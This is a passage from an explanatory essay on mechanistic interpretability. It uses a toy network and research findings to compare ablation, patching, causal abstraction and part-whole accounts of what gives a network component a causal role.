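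The four components can be switched on in 24 orders. In half of them, a comes before b, so a adds 1 to the output and b adds nothing. In the other half, b comes first and adds 1 because a is still off. When a is switched on later, it supplies 1 but b drops to 0, so the output doesn't change. Averaged over all 24 orders, a and b each contribute 0.5. Component c always adds 0 and d always adds −0.3, so the four values sum to the output of 0.7.

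| Component | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Actual cause of "y above 0.5"? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (main carrier) | 0 | 1 | −1 | yes | 0.5 |
| b (silent backup) | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0.5 |
| c (unused copy) | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| d (suppressor) | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | no | −0.3 |

An engineer deciding what she can delete without harm needs the total effect, which gives the right answer for a provided she deletes nothing else. The total effect would mislead someone who wants to know what produced the output in the normal run; that person should use the direct effect or the actual-cause test. The Shapley value doesn't suit either purpose particularly well. It gives a and b equal credit because it averages over damaged versions of the network, and in half of those b produces the output. Every measure assigns c no role.

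### What replaces the component

The figures in the table come from zero ablation, and other replacement values can give different results. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument that researchers should use activations from another input, because zeros and means both take a model too far from the activations it could actually produce.

The next table shows the example network's output after each kind of replacement, when later components can change as a result. The means are calculated assuming the two inputs are equally common.

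| Replacement | y when x = 1 | y when x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.7 | 0 |
| a set to zero | 0.7 | 0 |
| a set to its mean, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| a set to its value on the other input | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| d set to zero | 1.0 | 0 |
| d set to its mean, −0.15 | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| d set to its value on the other input | 1.0 | −0.3 |

When x = 1, none of the three methods detects a, because b makes up any shortfall. When x = 0, zeroing a changes nothing, since a is already 0, but the other two replacements raise y. Replacing d with its mean has half the effect of zeroing it. Resample ablation, which takes the value from a randomly chosen input, would give the same result as the mean on average, but only because half the draws change nothing and the other half have the full effect.

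In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) place all these methods on one scale. They pair each prompt with a partner that calls for the opposite answer. The dose is λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, where v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the component's values on the two prompts, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the current prompt. A dose of +1 leaves the component as it was, 0 removes whatever distinguishes the two prompts, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. For a with x = 1, m is 0.5 and Δ is −1, so ablation to zero is a dose of −1 and ablation to the mean is a dose of 0. With x = 0, ablation to zero is a dose of +1, which changes nothing. In a real model, the dose varies from one pair of prompts to the next, and experimenters who use a standard ablation don't choose it. Two studies can therefore disagree about a component simply because they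 gave it different doses.

### Breaking a good run and restoring a broken one

The direction of a patch also matters. Let x = 1 be the clean input and x = 0 the corrupted one. Noising, which copies a's corrupted value of 0 into the clean run, leaves y at 0.7, so a is not necessary to keep y above the threshold. Denoising, which copies a's clean value of 1 into the corrupted run, raises y from 0 to 1.0, so a is sufficient to raise y above it. Noising a and b together lowers y to −0.3, so the pair is necessary. Patching b alone has no effect in either direction, because its normal value is 0 on both inputs.

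Noising and denoising show necessity and sufficiency only in a qualified sense. A component that passes the noising test is necessary given how the rest of the network reacts to its loss, and here the rest reacts by replacing it. A component that passes the denoising test is sufficient given everything that the corrupted run still supplies, and its clean value also includes the results of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into a score for "Prize". Noising shows that the head and the neuron are both necessary. Denoising picks out only the neuron, because its clean value already contains the result of the head's copying, so the test doesn't show that the neuron does the whole task.

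### Self-repair in language models

Real networks can also compensate for damage, as the backup in the example network does. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared the direct effect on the top-scoring token with the total effect of replacing the layer's output. The total effect was smaller for most layers and prompts, although they had expected it to be at least as large because damage to one layer should spread to others. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often raised its own contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. Late layers of neurons, which normally lower the top token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two reactions together restored about 70 per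 cent of the lost score.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For component a it is 0 − (−1) = 1, a complete repair. In real models they found self-repair in many later-layer heads, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original direct effect,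 so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair came from the model's final normalisation step rather than from backup components. Before computing its scores, a language model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was greatest. The stream shrank on about 91 per cent of those tokens under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Part of the apparent repair therefore depends on what the experimenter puts in the head's place.

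More recently, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) divided the repair into separate amounts in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They ablated the heads that supply the right name in the Mary-and-John task and wrote the harm at the output as H = D − R − B − N. D is the direct contribution removed, R is the relief from heads that normally suppress the right name and now do so less, B is the net change in all other components, and N comes from the final division. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 was relief from suppression and 0.51 came from the other components.

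The amount of compensation varied with model size. After a loss of 0.5 logits (estimated by interpolating between ablations), Pythia-410M recovered all of it and ended about 0.05 logits above its starting point, while Pythia-12B was still down about 0.38. The smaller model normally suppresses the correct name by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger one, so it can recover more by reducing that suppression. A head could therefore have nearly the same direct effect in two models but a much larger total effect in the bigger one.

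### Dormant backups or released opposition

Relief from suppression can look like self-repair even when no backup component takes over. Suppose the example network had no b, and d were −0.3a instead of −0.3x. With x = 1, ablating a would remove its direct contribution of 1 but also set d to 0, so y would fall by only 0.7, from 0.7 to 0. The 0.3 difference between a's direct contribution and the fall in y would look like repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair generally works this way, and that the components that seem to compensate are "counterweights" that were coupled to the ablated component before the ablation.

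The experiments used four open models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the dose applied to these neurons and measured the contribution of 81 downstream directions. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the dose, and for 52 of the 68 it grew as the neurons' signal weakened. The contribution of one direction in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses between them fairly well. A component that stays off until the loss of signal reaches some threshold would not produce a straight line.

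But a straight line does not show that a component was opposing anything in the intact network. When x = 1, b contributes 0.5 − 0.5λ, which falls in a straight line as the dose λ increases but equals zero at the normal dose of +1. Ahmad and colleagues found that some directions were inert in the intact models and others opposed the verdict. The weights fix in advance how both kinds will respond, so "standing coupling" fairly describes either. The difference still matters for role claims, because a component that opposes the answer in normal runs is doing something in them, whereas b has at most an unexercised competence. The evidence also comes mainly from one task. In a smaller test on GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach behaved as counterweights.

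Whichever picture is right, finding such components requires ablating more than one component at a time. Ablating b or c alone has no effect. Once a is removed, removing b as well lowers y from 0.7 to −0.3, while removing c still has no effect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this comparison to rank components by how much their ablation effect grows after a chosen primary set is removed. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on every measure of single components in the intact network.

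In GPT-2 small, removing the three Name Mover Heads changed the correct name's lead by only 0.28 from 2.57. The new ranking, based on the model without those heads, separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best ranking based on the intact model scored 0.665. When three other heads were removed instead, with similar damage to the model, the score was about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not only on the amount of damage.

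Neuroscientists have used the same strategy. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a motor area that mice have in both halves of the brain, whose activity predicts the animal's next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the waiting period ended. Each side could maintain the movement plan and restore the other, which the researchers could not have established by silencing only one side.

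### Redundancy and Shapley values in trained networks

Besides components that can compensate for each other, networks contain many that seem to matter little. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, reports that researchers could remove 70 to 90 per cent of the attention heads in BERT, an older language model, with minimal loss of performance. In a six-layer model with 48 heads, ablating each head separately caused a substantial drop in performance in 17 cases. Some of the dispensable heads had attention patterns that people could easily interpret, while some critical ones did not, so an interpretable pattern is weak evidence that a head has a causal role.

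In *Who Does What in Deep Learning*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) estimated neurons' Shapley values to see how networks distribute work among them. They first trained small networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, some with a penalty on large weights. In the penalised networks, removing the 40 neurons with the highest values cut accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 did not reduce accuracy. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 still left accuracy at 50 per cent, so the work was spread more widely.

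The next experiments removed experts from Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer contains eight "experts", blocks of neurons, and the model routes each token through only some of them. Removing one expert in the first layer reduced average accuracy over several simple tasks by 16 per cent from 87.8 per cent, while removing all seven others in that layer had no significant effect. On a set of school mathematics problems, the intact model scored about 65 per cent. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values for arithmetic reduced accuracy by 14 per cent, while removing the 40 with the highest values reduced it to zero. Removing only the expert with the lowest value slightly improved accuracy, which is consistent with that expert having a negative value, like component d.

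These removals show that the ranking is informative, at least at its two ends. They are less informative about components like a and b. Because a Shapley value is an average, a middling one could belong to a component that always contributes a little or to one that contributes a lot but only when another is absent. Pairwise ablations like those of Gong and colleagues would distinguish the two cases.

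### Whether causal relevance is too cheap

Interventionism counts both the spark and the oxygen as causes of a fire, but nobody would ordinarily say that the oxygen in a room has the role of starting fires. Neural networks also contain many such background conditions. Suppose the output of the example network were g(a + b + d), where g equals 1 on every input. Setting g to 0 would reduce y to 0, a total effect of 0.7, which is larger than that of any of the four components. If making a difference were enough for a role, g would have the largest role in the network and a similar role in every other task that used the same output.

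Patching already excludes g, because g has the same value on both inputs, so copying it from one to the other changes nothing. The philosopher C. Kenneth Waters draws a related distinction between potential causes and causes whose actual variation explains the actual variation in the effect. But patching can exclude too much. Patching between the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, for example, would miss any component that establishes that the answer is a place, because such a component, like g, is constant across the two prompts. Yet it seems to do part of the task.

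Woodward replies that causes differ in ways that matter for explanation, and he singles out specificity and proportionality. A cause is specific, in one of his senses, if many different values of the cause lead to many different values of the effect. A radio's tuning dial is specific with respect to which programme one hears, while the power switch is not. An attention head that can copy any of several hundred names is like the dial. A positive factor that multiplies all the scores equally is more like a volume knob, because it never changes which name has the highest score.

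Specificity is less decisive when the outcome is a number. Varying g smoothly varies y smoothly, so g has very fine control over the size of y. One can deny g a role only on the grounds that it takes a single value in normal runs, which relies on Waters's distinction again. The choice of goal state therefore affects whether g looks like background.

Proportionality requires describing a cause with enough detail to account for the effect and no more. In the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet patch. "The patch was red" describes the cause better than "the patch was scarlet", since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson patch. The same idea applies to sets of components. Ablating a, b and c together takes y below the threshold, but ablating c is unnecessary and ablating a alone is not enough, so the proportional cause is ablating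 a and b.

A similar mismatch can occur between neurons and the features they track. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, built a language model whose units perform explicit logical operations and found that the model used certain features causally, although the individual units tracking them were redundant. A role claim about one such unit would be at the wrong level, but a claim about the feature might be correct.

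Showing that a component is a specific and proportional cause of an outcome establishes that it matters, but not what operation it performs. Hu and colleagues distinguish these as causal relevance and causal role. To get from the first to the second, they propose that the researcher state the operation she thinks the component performs, then work out where and when an intervention should have effects, which downstream quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same.

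Measuring component d's effect on y cannot distinguish between two hypotheses about what d does. The first is that d subtracts 0.3 whenever x is 1, and the second is that it subtracts 30 per cent of whatever a supplies. Both predict the same values in normal runs, and both predict that zeroing d raises y from 0.7 to 1.0. Setting a to 0 and reading d does distinguish them, because d stays at −0.3 under the first hypothesis, which is correct, and goes to 0 under the second.

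*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has two separate tracks. One track compares methods for locating the components and connections that matter most to a task. The other compares methods for matching parts of a model's activity to a variable in an account of how the task is done. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activity into features that people can interpret, did no better on the second track than plain neurons.

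## Causal abstraction: the component realizes a step of an algorithm

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can in principle work out every causal fact about it, because the weights and the arithmetic determine what would happen under any intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that these facts don't explain the network's answers, since nobody can see the principle behind an answer in a long list of numbers. The paper looks for that principle in a simpler causal model, an algorithm with a few variables that people understand. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the two have matching effects, and a component that matches one of the algorithm's variables then has that variable's role. For example, an attention head might match a variable that holds the name to copy.

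### Matching components to variables

A natural algorithm for the example network is "store whether x is present, then report it". As a causal model, it has an input X, a stored variable P = X and a report R = P, each of which is 0 or 1.

A mapping from the network to this algorithm has two parts. The first part divides the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus one for network variables with no counterpart in the algorithm. The second part is a set of rules that translate each group's values into values of the matching variable. A rule may leave some values untranslated, but it must be able to produce every value that the algorithm's variable can take. In the example, x translates directly into X, while y translates into R = 1 if it is above 0.5 and into R = 0 otherwise. We still need to find out which components match P.

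The mapping is exact if, for every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart ω(i) in the algorithm,

τ(Run(network under i)) = Run(algorithm under ω(i)).

Here Run gives the values of all variables after the intervention, and τ applies the translation rules. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues prove that any such mapping combines three simplifications: dropping some variables, merging others into one, and treating several values as the same.

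### Interchange interventions

The usual test of a mapping is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that the researcher carries out on the network and the algorithm in parallel:

1. Choose a base input and a source input.
2. Run the network and the algorithm on the source input. Record the activity of the matched components and the value of the algorithm's variable.
3. Run both on the base input, but overwrite the components and the variable with the recorded values.
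4. Translate the network's output and compare it with the algorithm's.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the two outputs agree. The example network has only two possible inputs, so there are four pairs of base and source. The algorithm's report always equals the source input, because the intervention sets P to the value it has on the source.

| Base x | Source x | Algorithm's report | y with a from the source run | y with a and b from the source run |
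|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If P corresponds to a alone, the network's output matches the algorithm's in three of the four trials. The exception is the third row, where a takes its x = 0 value in an x = 1 run, and b compensates by keeping y above the threshold. If P corresponds to a and b together, b also takes its source value of 0, y falls to −0.3, and the outputs match in all four trials. So the role of storing whether x is present belongs to the pair, not to either member alone.

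Three out of four is also just one trial better than the score from patching c, which has no path to the output. Patching c agrees with the algorithm in two of the four trials, because nothing needs to change when base and source are the same. Patching b alone or d alone gives the same score.

Treating the pair as the unit also explains the backup's behaviour. Forcing a to 0 while x is 1 changes the pair from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Both states put y above 0.5 whichever value x has, so both can translate into P = 1. The network still contains the information that x is present, but in the other member of the pair.

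Component d falls into the leftover group because the report only concerns whether y is above 0.5. An algorithm for the exact value of y needs another variable. One with P = X, D = 0.3X and R = P − D passes every interchange intervention if we match the pair {a, b} to P and d to D with its sign reversed. The rival hypothesis that d removes 30 per cent of what a supplies would make D equal to 0.3P. It fails when we give a and b their x = 0 values in an x = 1 run, because it predicts an output of 0 and the network gives −0.3.

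### A relation between levels

P causes R in the algorithm, and a and b cause y in the network. Realization connects the two descriptions. The pair (a, b) realizes P but does not cause it in the way that it causes y. Setting the pair to (1, 0) is already setting P to 1, so no second event follows. No one can hold P at 1 while changing the pair to (0, 0), because the translation rule maps that state to P = 0. Tests for causation rely on varying the cause and the effect separately, which is impossible here.

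Realization still depends on causal facts at both levels. The unused copy c always has the same value as P in normal runs, but it fails half the trials because intervening on it doesn't have the same effect as intervening on P.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, turn this into a general condition, "no computation without abstraction": a system implements a computation only if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system, perhaps after a change of coordinates. One of their examples is a small hand-built network that receives two pairs of items and judges whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm has a variable for "the first two items match", which the network realizes jointly in two hidden units, as the equality of their values.

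The network's second hidden layer realizes no step of the algorithm, although everything the output receives passes through it. So a component can be causally indispensable and still have no role under this relation, at least relative to an algorithm that omits the step it performs.

### Several circuits and algorithms for one network

Like {a, b}, the sets {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, b, c, d} pass all four trials and so match P. Preferring the smallest set is enough to choose between them here, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found that no rule this simple works for trained networks.

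They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many algorithms compute XOR from simpler logical steps. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for circuits, which they define as sub-networks with a path from inputs to outputs.

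They tried the two main strategies in the field. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers found 85 circuits that each gave every answer correctly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to assign logical operations to the neurons that fitted each neuron's activity and inputs, or about 45,500 in all.

A single neuron can be interpreted in several ways. If its activity is the sum of the two binary inputs, it takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If we split these values between 0 and 1, the neuron detects whether at least one input is on, and if we split them between 1 and 2, it detects whether both are. Each interpretation holds only if the later neurons can be interpreted consistently with it.

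The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for the neurons that realize it. With only two candidate algorithms for XOR, 159 mappings between an algorithm and the network had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. These results therefore didn't determine which algorithm the network was running or which neurons realized it.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

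Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four operations. Language models are much larger than these networks, which would tend to raise the number, and are trained on far more varied tasks, which would tend to lower it, so these trends give little idea of how many explanations to expect in them. In a network with two layers of 128 neurons that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final section alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues could not search the earlier layers.

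Some of these explanations might fail a stricter test. Méloux and colleagues note that interchange intervention accuracy does not fully implement causal abstraction, which must also account for the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out. They also considered preferring the sparsest explanation, but sparsity did not identify a unique explanation in their experiments. They doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

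### When any algorithm fits

The mappings so far match whole neurons or components to variables. Trained networks often spread information across many neurons, so researchers usually redescribe a layer's activity in new coordinates and match variables to those. The intervention converts the activity to the new coordinates, replaces some of those coordinates with their values from the source run, and converts the result back.

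The choice of coordinates can greatly affect which component appears to have a role. Suppose a researcher describes a and c using u = c and v = a − c. This loses no information, since a = u + v. In normal runs, v is always 0. The researcher then maps P to u and b. Replacing u and b in an x = 1 run with their x = 0 values, while v stays at 0, sets a, b and c to 0, and y falls to −0.3 as the algorithm requires. The mapping passes all four trials.

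Changing c cannot affect y, even though the network appears to store the variable partly in c. The intervention worked only because changing u while holding v fixed also changes a.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with complete freedom in choosing coordinates, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
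2. No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that would produce it.
4. The network has enough room, in the right order, to fit the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions whose replacement values come from runs on actual inputs, possibly with earlier interventions of the same kind. Roughly, it holds because an unrestricted mapping can compute the algorithm itself. The second assumption allows the mapping to identify the input from a layer's activity and calculate the values of the algorithm's variables. The third ensures that the mapping can convert the result back into activity that produces the required output. The paper describes such a mapping as an extreme form of overfitting, because it needs perfect information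 about the network and its activity.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a mapping from limited data, so they also tried to train three kinds. The first left neurons as they were, the second allowed linear changes of coordinates that preserve distances, and the third used an invertible neural network that could learn complicated non-linear changes.

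In one experiment, a small network solved the task of comparing two pairs of items. With linear mappings, accuracy was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests that the network makes the comparisons in those earlier layers. With non-linear mappings, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons happen. The most complex mappings reached over 80 per cent accuracy even on networks with random weights.

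They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences of the Mary-and-John type. The algorithm's one inner variable recorded whether the two names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex non-linear mapping gave nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every stage, including before any training. The researchers also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, since the models didn't meet its fifth assumption. High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a component has the role in question unless one also knows how flexible the mapping was.

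### Restricting the mapping

One response is to allow only simple mappings. Much of the field already does this, on the hypothesis that networks encode information linearly. The Pythia results offer some support, because the accuracy of linear mappings in the largest model rose roughly as its ability to do the task improved. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they can't justify it formally. In some cases, the linear mapping was also more accurate than the model itself, so the mapping may have partly learned the task.

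Geiger, Harding and Icard describe evidence against allowing only linear mappings. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can learn to repeat sequences using clearly non-linear codes, so a researcher using only linear mappings would miss variables that these networks use. As of 2025, though, they knew of no pretrained large language model that realized a causal variable non-linearly.

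Requiring the mapping to be linear also doesn't exclude every misleading match, since the coordinates u and v are linear in a and c. Requiring it to preserve distances would rule out u and v, but would still allow a direction along which a and c rise equally. Matching P to that direction together with b also passes all four trials and gives half the credit to c.

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) propose a different kind of restriction, which they call mechanism-level abstraction. It requires that interventions match and that each step of the algorithm correspond to its own arrangement of low-level parts. The example network shows how demanding this could be. The algorithm's report depends only on P, but y also depends on d, which receives x directly and bypasses the pair {a, b}. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet the stricter condition.

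### Requiring generalization

Another response is to test whether a mapping still works on inputs that weren't used to find it. Sutter and colleagues tried this with the Mary-and-John task. The non-linear mapping did well on new sentences with names from the training sentences, but its accuracy was low when the names were also new.

Geiger, Harding and Icard base their reply to the theorem mainly on generalization. They don't regard the result as a disaster, because a researcher can use each mapping, however contrived, to work out how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. If the only aim is to explain one precisely specified behaviour, they are inclined to accept that the network implements any algorithm with such a mapping. But researchers usually observe a small sample of behaviour and want to know what the network will do next.

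Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If she does this by comparing each pair separately and then comparing the two results, she should be able to do the same with a pair of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, the original test did not reveal the general ability the algorithm describes. Geiger, Harding and Icard apply the same standard to neural networks. They expect a mapping to predict new cases if it picks out variables native to how the network works, and they cite research in which linear mappings helped predict language models' behaviour on altered versions of a task.

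They also describe a circuit that computes the final answer directly from all four items. No part of it stores whether the second two items match, but under a suitable change of coordinates, the algorithm that compares the pairs first is still an abstraction of it. They think it makes sense to doubt that the circuit really compares the pairs first, as many people would, once we ask how it would handle new kinds of items. Its behaviour on the original items cannot show this.

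Testing on new inputs does not expose the problem with c, however. Components a and c both equal x on every input, so the coordinates u and v would work just as well on new ones. An ordinary patch of c reveals the error because it leaves y unchanged. A convincing role claim therefore needs both tests on new inputs, to guard against overfitting, and interventions on the component alone, to check that it contributes to the output.

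### Accepting several answers

One could instead accept that a network has several correct role assignments. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable if the purpose is to predict or control behaviour. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that assume different underlying entities but give identical predictions.

Accepting several answers is clearly right in some cases. Component d has no role in the algorithm that outputs whether x is present, but it has one in the algorithm that calculates y. These assignments don't conflict, because they describe the network in different amounts of detail and explain different goal states. The XOR explanations are harder to accept together because they concern the same behaviour at the same level of detail. Under one, a neuron may detect "at least one", while under another it detects "both".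 Either is enough for a researcher who only wants to reproduce the network's answers, but which of the two the neuron detects remains unknown.

Researchers may be able to compare roles across networks without settling this first. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate whether two models share an interpretation, they create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged, and then compare the models' internal activity. The score is 1 if a model resembles its own variants no more than it resembles the other model and that model's variants, and 0 if its own variants are always closer.

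Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sorted the list and two that counted, and produced 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so their answers gave little indication of which algorithm they used. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The method could therefore detect broad similarities as well as exact matches.

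They then applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the Mary-and-John task. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits, each fairly consistent across model sizes. The scores matched those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but only 0.13 between them. If further work confirms this, researchers could study a component's role in a small model and apply the result to a larger one.

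Sun and Toneva could not fully explain some exceptions, such as a raised score between Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small. The method also depends on circuits that other researchers had already identified, because its users have to know which components they can safely alter. If a model has several valid circuits, as the XOR networks did, the choice of circuit could affect the score.

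## Parthood: the component belongs to the whole that does the task

The algorithm's stored variable matched the pair {a, b}, but neither member alone. One could still credit a with a role because it is part of a pair that has one, as a rower gets credit for being in a winning crew. Researchers talk in a similar way when they say that they have decomposed a network or that a head belongs to a circuit.

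### The principles of parthood

Philosophers call the formal study of parts and wholes mereology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003) gives three principles that most theories accept:

- Reflexivity: everything is part of itself.
- Transitivity: any part of a part of a thing is part of that thing.
- Antisymmetry: no two things are parts of each other.

A proper part of a thing is any part other than the thing itself. Most philosophers add a fourth principle, supplementation: if a thing has a proper part, it has another part that shares no part with the first.

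Sets of components in the example network obey all four principles. The set {a} is a proper part of {a, b}, which is a proper part of the whole network, so {a} is a proper part of the network. Removing {a} leaves {b, c, d}. But {c} also fits the principles, although nothing in the network reads c. The principles concern only what contains what, so being part of the network is too weak a condition for having a role. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an item in a machine's manual counts as a component whether or not it interacts with the other parts.

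A more promising claim is that the component's activity is part of the network's performance of the task, as the first act is part of a performance of a play. But the strength of this claim depends on how much the performance includes. If it includes everything that happens in the network between input and output, then c's taking the value 1 is part of it. We could exclude c's activity by counting only the events that do the task, but we would already have to know which events those are. Similarly, a rower may hum in the boat while the crew rows, but her humming is not part of the rowing. Excluding it requires a further condition, which accounts of mechanistic constitution try to supply.

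### Why roles do not pass down to smaller parts

Parthood is transitive, but having a role is not. In a standard example, a handle is a functional part of a door and the door is a functional part of a house, but the handle is not a functional part of the house. The usual explanation is that the handle is still part of the house, but "functional part" is a narrower relation than "part". Narrowing a transitive relation can make it non-transitive.

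The pair {a, b} has the role of storing whether x is present. Component b, which equals max(0, x − a), has a weight of −1 on a. This weight is part of the pair, but it doesn't store anything. Its role is to keep b at 0 while a is working. Setting the weight to 0 turns b into a copy of x. When x = 1, the pair's state becomes (1, 1) instead of (1, 0), and y rises from 0.7 to 1.7. When x = 0, everything stays at 0. The pair still stores whether x is present, and the network still gives the right answer on both inputs.

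The same applies to a Name Mover Head, which has nearly 200,000 weights. Some determine where the head attends and others determine what it writes. Copying a name takes both, so no single weight copies names, although each belongs to a head that does. Similarly, component a does not inherit the pair's role by belonging to the pair. It may have its own role, such as carrying the signal in the normal run, but that needs separate evidence.

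### Choosing the parts

Neurons, heads and layers are clearly parts of a network, because each has its own weights and the program computes its output separately. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that these are the natural divisions of a trained network. For instance, single layers seem too coarse, and some research suggests that language models spread representations over several layers.

Directions in activation space are less like ordinary parts, because the same state can be split exactly into different sets of directions. Suppose two neurons have activities of 3 and 2. This state is 3 times the first neuron's axis, (1, 0), plus 2 times the second's, (0, 1). It is also 2.5 times the diagonal (1, 1) plus 0.5 times (1, −1).

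A whole can be divided in more than one way, as when we cut a cake into left and right halves or into front and back halves. But the left half and the front half share a quarter of the cake, whereas the diagonal and the first neuron's axis share only zero. Varzi (2014), in *Formal Theories of Parthood*, sets out one standard definition of a sum: z is the sum of x and y if both are parts of z and every part of z overlaps at least one of them. The plane of the two neurons' possible activities contains the diagonal, which overlaps neither axis. So if directions are parts of the plane, the plane is not the sum of the two axes by this definition. Anyone who calls directions parts has to use a different notion of sum.

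Some researchers divide the weights instead of the activity. They write the network's full list of weights as a sum of several lists, called parameter components, and look for a division in which the network needs only a few components to process each input. Unlike a pattern of activity, a parameter component exists between runs, as a head does. But a weight of 1 can be the sum of 0.6 from one parameter component and 0.4 from another, so parameter components too are terms in a sum rather than separate pieces of the network.

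Many researchers use sparse autoencoders to choose directions. An autoencoder's first half turns a layer's activity into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Its second half assigns a direction to each entry, multiplies the direction by the entry's value, and adds up the results to approximate the original activity. Training favours close approximations that use few entries. Each entry, with its direction, is called a feature. Williams and colleagues warn that "feature" can also mean the property of the input that the direction stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. That property, unlike the direction, could not be part of a network.

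### Feature decompositions are not unique

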